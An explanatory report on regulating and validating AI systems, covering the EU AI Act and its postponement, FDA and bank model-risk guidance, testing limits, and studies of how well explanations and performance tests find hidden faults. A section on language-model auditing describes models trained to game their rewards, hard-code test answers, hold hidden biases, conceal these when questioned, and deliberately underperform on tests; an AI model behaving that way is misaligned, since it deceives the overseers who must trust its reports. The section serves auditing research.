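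Most of these duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Four of them, all in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), closely resemble methods described so far:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For the eye-disease model, these might well include use with handheld cameras.
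- **Data governance (Article 10).** The provider must examine where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what biases and gaps it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The provider must prepare a file that lets authorities check whether the system complies, and must keep it up to date.
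- **Instructions for use (Article 13).** The provider must tell the organisations that use the system about its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous.

Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical file starts with items such as the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other hardware and software. Later items include datasheets on the training data and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, so the law has adopted the central ideas of Gebru and Mitchell. But the file is meant for different readers, namely regulators and official assessors, and a customer such as the charity would normally receive only the instructions for use.

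A company that adapts another provider's system and thereby makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the law to require the original provider to give that company enough documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have an incentive to include such a statement routinely, which would leave reusers with a warning but little information.

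The amendment also addresses an obstacle to measuring errors by subgroup. The hospital group could not report results by ethnicity because its clinics had not recorded it, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they deleted it afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

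These duties mostly do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU will instead add corresponding requirements to each sector's laws, which is why EASA presented its own proposal as a response to the AI Act.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

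| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | CV-sorting software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | Eye-disease model sold as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that companies did not yet have the means to comply. Legislators cited missing standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities, and concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For example, it requires "sufficiently representative" data but does not specify how many handheld photographs would be enough. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what the Act requires,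 and regulators may disagree.

The record supports this explanation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The new dates could therefore face the same pressure.

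Some critics think the amendment only delays the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators should have reduced the duties rather than postponed them.

The case against waiting is that people will go longer without the Act's protection. If a CV-sorting program wrongly rejects someone in 2027, its provider will not yet have had to check its data for bias under these rules. Governments seem to have accepted this drawback fairly readily. In the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which records statements on the final text, Belgium regretted a separate delay to the labelling of AI-generated content but did not object to the new high-risk dates.

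The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties for longer. If a provider has sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy an eye-disease model in 2030 that never had to meet them, because the first copy went on sale in July 2028. The exemption will probably matter less for models that developers often redesign, but it gives providers a reason to keep an old design even when a better one is available.

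## The case for judging systems by measured performance

A clinic that buys a poorly documented eye-disease model can still test it on its own patients. Supporters of judging systems by measured performance argue that a model does harm through its outputs, and that a test directly measures how often those outputs are wrong, while an explanation or specification is only indirect evidence. They conclude that people can safely use a system nobody can explain or fully specify, provided they test it well in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it in use.

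### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London set out the medical version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though it remains uncertain why it works. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients improved.

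London also points out that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and only a series of clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers had to stop one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not.

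Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say how much each factor counted, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Testers can at least run a model on thousands of old cases and count its errors. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model missed 3% of diseased patients and a readable one missed 5%, the readable one would miss 200 more in every 10,000 diseased patients.

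London thinks the mistake in the asthma case would have been to decide who needed the usual care by predicting who would die while receiving it. He would restrict each model to the specific decision it has been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. His explanation is fair, but someone has to notice that the prediction does not fit the decision, and in this case the researchers noticed because they could read a rule.

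*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against London's charge. One point in the paper's favour is that the more accurate model will not always save more lives, because patients benefit only if doctors act sensibly on its output.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a pill has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local cameras, records and patients. A model's success at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that it will work at another. London's conditions partly address this problem, since he wants developers to test models on several datasets, compare them with existing care in trials, and audit them after release.

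### From outside data to staged release

The usual starting point is outside validation, which means testing a finished model on data from places that contributed nothing to its training. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises that test data should generally come from several such places. Tests of this kind showed that the pneumonia classifier was recognising hospitals and that a widely used hospital model predicted sepsis poorly.

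Old data can still differ from what a model receives in daily work. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model processes live cases, but staff do not see its outputs. The developers later compare the outputs with the staff's decisions and the patients' outcomes. They might discover that a blood result reaches the model three hours later than the training records suggested. Because staff do not see the outputs, silent running puts no patient at risk, but it also cannot show what happens when people act on them. The pneumonia network would have passed, because asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care and survived.

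To measure a model's effect on patients, researchers need to run a trial in clinical use. They might randomly choose which doctors see the model's output, then compare deaths or lost sight among the two groups' patients. The result includes the effects of doctors ignoring good advice or trusting bad advice, which an accuracy score leaves out. A trial of the pneumonia network could have revealed its fault, but patients might have died as a result, so such trials need someone with the authority to stop them early.

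In a staged release, the developer starts with a small share of users and expands only if results stay within limits set beforehand. Suppose a screening programme sees 100,000 patients a year, and a new model makes a serious error on one patient in 1,000. If the first stage covers 3,000 patients, the error has a 95% chance of occurring at least once, and on average it will affect three people instead of 100. This helps only if somebody recognises the error when it happens.

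### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change after release, which engineers call drift. To detect it, they compare whole batches of inputs, often month by month. A common measure from credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the inputs into bands and compares the share eᵢ of the test data in each band with the share aᵢ in recent use:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

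The index is zero if the shares are identical. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable and investigate a value above 0.25. The table applies the formula to the customer whose share of night images was 30% instead of 2%.

| Images | Share in testing | Share in use | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 70% | 0.09 |
| Night | 2% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |

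The result is far above the alarm level, but a smaller shift would cause no alarm. If night images rose from 2% to 5% of the total, the index would be only about 0.03, although the first detector's expected error would rise from 1.78% to 2.95%. The index does not reach the alarm level of 0.25 until night images make up about 14% of the total. At that point the first detector's error would be about 6.5% and the second's only 2.4%. The same alarm level can therefore be much too high for one model and adequate for another, so a team that knows its error in each band should set its own.

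The index also misses any change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose a hospital stops sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. The mix of patients hasn't changed, so the index stays at zero, but the model now badly underestimates the risk to asthmatics.

The hospital can detect this change only by comparing predictions with outcomes, but an overall comparison may not be enough. Suppose 50 of its next 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and 11% of the others die, as predicted. The model predicts about 107 deaths in total and about 115 occur, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the asthmatics, it predicts two or three deaths and about ten occur, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Outcome data can also be delayed or missing. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and nobody labels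 most of the images that a car's detector processes.

### Approving model updates in advance

Developers who detect drift often want to retrain the model, but medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a bounded set of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The table shows the plan's three parts, with an invented example for the eye-disease model.

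| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the model to accept photographs from one type of handheld camera |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests, pass marks and how users receive the update | Test on 500 handheld photographs of diseased eyes from new clinics; release only if the model misses at most 5% overall and 8% among patients aged 60 or over |
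| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how the tests address them | Accuracy on tabletop photographs might fall, so repeat the original test as well |

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan may include automatic updates or updates that differ between hospitals. If the manufacturer releases a retrained model that misses its pass mark, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

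This arrangement relies heavily on measured performance, since the FDA authorises the tests and pass marks before the updated model exists. A manufacturer should therefore not be able to pass through repeated attempts. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team tests 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data.

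The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. It contains recommendations, although the FDA's power to authorise plans comes from statute. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for other regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments on testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

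### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

US bank supervisors adopted a similar approach earlier, in SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists the three core elements of validation under that guidance as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. To assess conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with actual results. If a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, the bank would have good reason to adjust or rebuild it.

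On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies keep all three elements in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but accept that examining a model's theory will not always be practical. For some models, they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. They also warn that an accurate and well-built model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it, which is close to London's reading of the asthma case.

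The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for the excluded systems in November, in which it calls AI "super intelligence". The framework suggests basing controls more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need closer control than an advanced one that drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

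### How much testing rare failures require

Testing has a statistical limit that better organisation cannot remove. Suppose a system completes n trials without failing, and the trials are independent and typical of its use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

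After 300 failure-free trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. That may be enough for a tool whose errors a doctor will catch. But to show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the kind of target set for critical aircraft software, they would need about three billion failure-free hours. One system running continuously would take over 340,000 years, and 10,000 systems would take 34 years. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

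In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London, published this objection to the testing of conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini added that if engineers start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and a system then runs for t hours without failure, they can claim only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. The problem is arguably worse for learned components, because developers have to start the failure-free record again each time they retrain the model, unless other evidence connects the new version with the old one.

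Redundancy would reduce the testing burden if channels failed independently. Two channels that each fail once in 32,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could support each channel's rate with about 96,000 failure-free hours, which ten test systems could complete in just over a year. But Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can justify assuming independence for software at these rates, and checking it directly would mean waiting for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures in the original target. The two camera detectors that performed poorly in heavy rain missed the same pedestrian 18 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A radar backup would probably share fewer of a camera's weaknesses, but engineers would still need evidence of how many it shared.

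Engineers can also combine tests with prior evidence, such as a mathematical proof or the record of a very similar system. Suppose this evidence makes them 90% confident that a system meets the target of one failure in a billion hours, and they believe a faulty system would fail about once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours without a failure, their confidence should rise to over 99%. But if a faulty system might fail only once in ten million hours, the same test would leave their confidence at about 90%, even though that failure rate is 100 times the target. Engineers would have to rule out such faults by analysing the design, which is much harder for a trained network.

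## Whether explanations or performance tests find hidden faults

Supporters of understandable models and supporters of measured performance disagree most about faults that nobody suspects. A team that suspects its detector of failing at night can test it on night images and will probably get a clear answer. A serious fault is harder to find when the model passes its developer's tests and nobody has a reason to look further. People found the asthma rule by reading a model, but one success doesn't establish how often reading works, or how often a better test would have worked instead. Researchers have since studied both methods on faulty models, in hospitals and in the laboratory.

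### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

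In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the septic patients. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have missed 82%. Of the septic patients the model identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

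Epic's figures were correct for the test it used. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by predicting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

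The model also used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this may have contributed to its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help. The model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, but it was proprietary. A doctor with the full list of inputs and weights might well have questioned the use of antibiotics without running any test. The case is therefore good evidence for outside testing and also supports disclosure, though less strongly.

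A test at one hospital can also mislead. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside tests of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. A hospital that relied on the most favourable of these tests would have found nothing wrong.

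Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert level at each one so that the model detected 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
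| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert level (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site, and this time the AUCs broadly agreed with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But if Michigan had copied Emory's alert level, it would have missed more than 40% of its septic patients, and probably many more. The AUCs also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site.

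The new alerts may have made the model look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order both. But sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small.

Outside testing found the fault in the first version, but not until about three years after its release. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using that version.

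### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

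A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and rated every Mount Sinai patient as high risk would therefore have scored 0.861 on that set.

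The researchers tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by training networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. They varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two places but kept the total number of cases the same.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new images from the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
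| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who chose among these networks by their ordinary test scores would have picked the worst one for Indiana. But the developer could have found a warning without outside data by reporting the results separately for each site. The network that scored 0.931 on the combined test scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

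An explanation helped to identify the cue. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of this network highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. However, the researchers already suspected that networks could recognise hospitals, and had built this one to test that. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably have changed little.

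Outside tests can miss faults like the asthma pattern, because a misleading cue may be present in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that had learned to detect the tube could do well in tests everywhere, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Later researchers have found similar problems in newer models. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays were accurate on images from familiar sources but inaccurate on those from new sources. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* examined three kinds of network that distinguish between two types of lung cancer. When the training data from a medical centre included only one of the cancers, the networks made almost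 no errors on that centre's cases of that cancer but more errors on its cases of the other.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test in *RoentMod*. Their program edits a real chest X-ray to add one disease while largely preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. In four existing models, adding one disease raised the predictions for others. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this increase may have been correct, because the program often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for a different change. Retraining a model on a mixture of real and edited images greatly reduced the effect and improved the AUC on outside data for five of six diseases.

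Tests on edited images can reveal a shortcut that ordinary test data would hide, but somebody has to decide what to edit. The program's dependence on metal tokens would have stayed hidden if no researcher had thought of removing them.

### Explanations that did not depend on the model

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change.

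Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. A person looking at the map could easily have thought the network was still using the bird. The researchers also found that a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the maps.

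They then trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images and the task. When an image contains a single object, a map may highlight it whatever the network has learned. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore a good reason to distrust a method on similar images, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

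A dishonest developer can also exploit the way explanations work. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants to build classifiers that discriminated on real records but appeared harmless on the altered inputs. Some classifiers decided purely on race, yet the explanations did not list race as an important factor for any test case.

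A simple performance test comparing these classifiers' decisions on real records by race would have shown an extreme difference. Explanations from LIME or SHAP are therefore poor evidence when the developer has a reason to hide something. Slack and colleagues did not study how often such explanations mislead people about honestly built models.

### Searching for a cue nobody has named

The most direct evidence on unsuspected faults comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a misleading cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its answer to the class associated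 with that cue more than 85% of the time.

The researchers tested saliency maps, a method that measures how much a network uses a concept the user specifies, and a method that lists the training images with most influence on an output. When they knew the cue and examined images containing it, saliency maps and the concept method could usually reveal a tag or stripes but struggled with the blurred background. When they looked only at images without the cue, as somebody who did not know about it might, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. Saliency maps also produced false alarms, often highlighting a tag that a sound network did not use.

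The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median scores.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
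|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model, although saliency maps and concept scores made them somewhat more doubtful, lowering the typical rating from 4 to 3. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw concept scores gave the faulty model a clearly negative rating.

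*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. It measures how far explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound ones. This measure is useful for comparing explanation methods, but a hospital with a single model usually has no sound version to compare it with.

### Clinicians and a biased model

An explanation can reveal a fault without helping the person who sees it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians assessed some cases alone and others with a model's predictions, some of which came from deliberately biased models. The researchers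 randomly chose which clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

| Help given | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect. But the explanations should have made the problem fairly obvious, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

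Each clinician saw only three cases with biased predictions and was trying to diagnose patients, not check a model. An auditor who reviewed hundreds of explanations before the model's release might have noticed the pattern. The result is strong evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard during diagnosis, but weaker evidence against using them in an audit.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

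Audits of this kind have had some success with language models. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams it is hard to tell which tools helped them find the objective. People also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the objective.

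In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by using a language model as the auditor. They implanted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The team implanted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods of training the copies not to disclose it, which made 56 models in all.

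The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with each copy and, in most trials, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and an audit counted as successful if at least one was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
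| Automated openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools test the model's behaviour and need no access to its internal calculations. Tools that use this access gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on copies trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on copies with the stronger concealment training. No tool of either kind did much better than ordinary chat on the most difficult copies, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

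Internal analysis helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor found this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. With another internal tool, which describes a model's activations in ordinary language, the auditor succeeded in 14 attempts, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two outside tools.

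The auditor sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it, like the clinicians who saw irrelevant features in the explanations. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor would probably make better use of such clues, so these results may underestimate what internal tools can do now.

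They could also overestimate it, because one narrow behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This is some of the best evidence for internal analysis, but the method requires the earlier version of the model.

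In another 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, teams without internal access could not identify language models that deliberately performed badly on tests. Test scores are least informative about such models, so internal analysis would be especially valuable for them if it worked.

### What the searchers knew and could use

The results make more sense when sorted by how much people knew before they started and what they had access to.

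| Case | What they knew in advance | What they could use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma rule | No specific fault | Readable rules and medical knowledge | Found before use |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Developer's results, which nobody had adequately checked | Scores and patient records | Found after about three years of use |
| Pneumonia classifier | Hospitals might differ | The model, its data and images from elsewhere | Found in research |
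| Dog-breed classifier | Nothing about the cue | Predictions and explanations | Doubts, but no clear rejection |
| Dog-breed classifier | Possible cues | Predictions and explanations | Rejected with one of three methods |
| AuditBench | Some hidden behaviour existed | Chat and one other tool | Found in 22% to 58% of audits, depending on the tool |

Explanations of opaque models have mainly helped people who already had a good idea of what to look for. Performance tests have a better record of finding unsuspected faults because nobody has to guess the cause. The Michigan researchers could count the patients the sepsis model missed without knowing why it was failing. They needed records of what happened to those patients and a sound definition of sepsis. Epic's own test lacked such a definition.

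Performance tests lose that advantage when the available outcomes contain the same mistake as the training data. This happened in the asthma case, where somebody had to compare what the model had learned with medical knowledge to find the fault. Readable models therefore make this type of fault easier to find, although the evidence consists largely of a few well-known cases. The studies of post-hoc explanations suggest that such explanations help much less.

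None of the experiments with planted faults fully reproduces the most important situation, a real audit. The auditor in AuditBench knew that every model had a hidden fault, whereas a real auditor may examine many sound models for each faulty one. If 5% of models had a serious fault, and a method flagged 58% of these but also 20% of sound models, only about 13% of the flagged models would be faulty.

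### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would mix faulty and sound models and not tell the auditors how many were faulty. The organisers would randomly assign each audit to one of four groups, with the same time and budget. One group would get test data from the place of use, another would get explanations and internal access, a third would get both, and the last would get only the developer's report. The organisers would count the faults found and the false alarms, and assess whether the auditors' advice would have prevented the harm.

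The faults should include both planted ones and ones that arose naturally, such as a shortcut that a later study discovered. Some should show up in outside data and others, like the asthma pattern, should not. Otherwise the choice of faults would largely determine which method performed better.

Such an experiment would need about 170 independent audits of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 35% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 75 in each group if the difference were as large as that between ordinary chat and the best tool in AuditBench. Human teams could hardly do so many audits, but AI auditors could, and the organisers could use a smaller number of human audits to check whether people get similar results.

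Even this experiment would cover only faults the organisers knew about. To learn about the rest, developers could have auditors record their findings under seal before a model's release, then compare them with the faults users report over the following years.

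## Whether documentation is complete and changes decisions

Documentation reduces risk only if it exists, contains what a user needs to judge the danger, and changes the user's decisions. Researchers have studied all three conditions, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets and can attach a documentation card to each one.

### How many models and datasets have a card

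In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card, or about 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. By 2025, the share of models with a card had risen to 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Many of these cards are very short, with a median length of about 238 words and a minimum of 11 characters.

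In July 2022, 28% of the datasets on the site had a non-empty card, compared with 40% of the models, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In January 2026, 498 of them had a model card.

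### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues used a program to check which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

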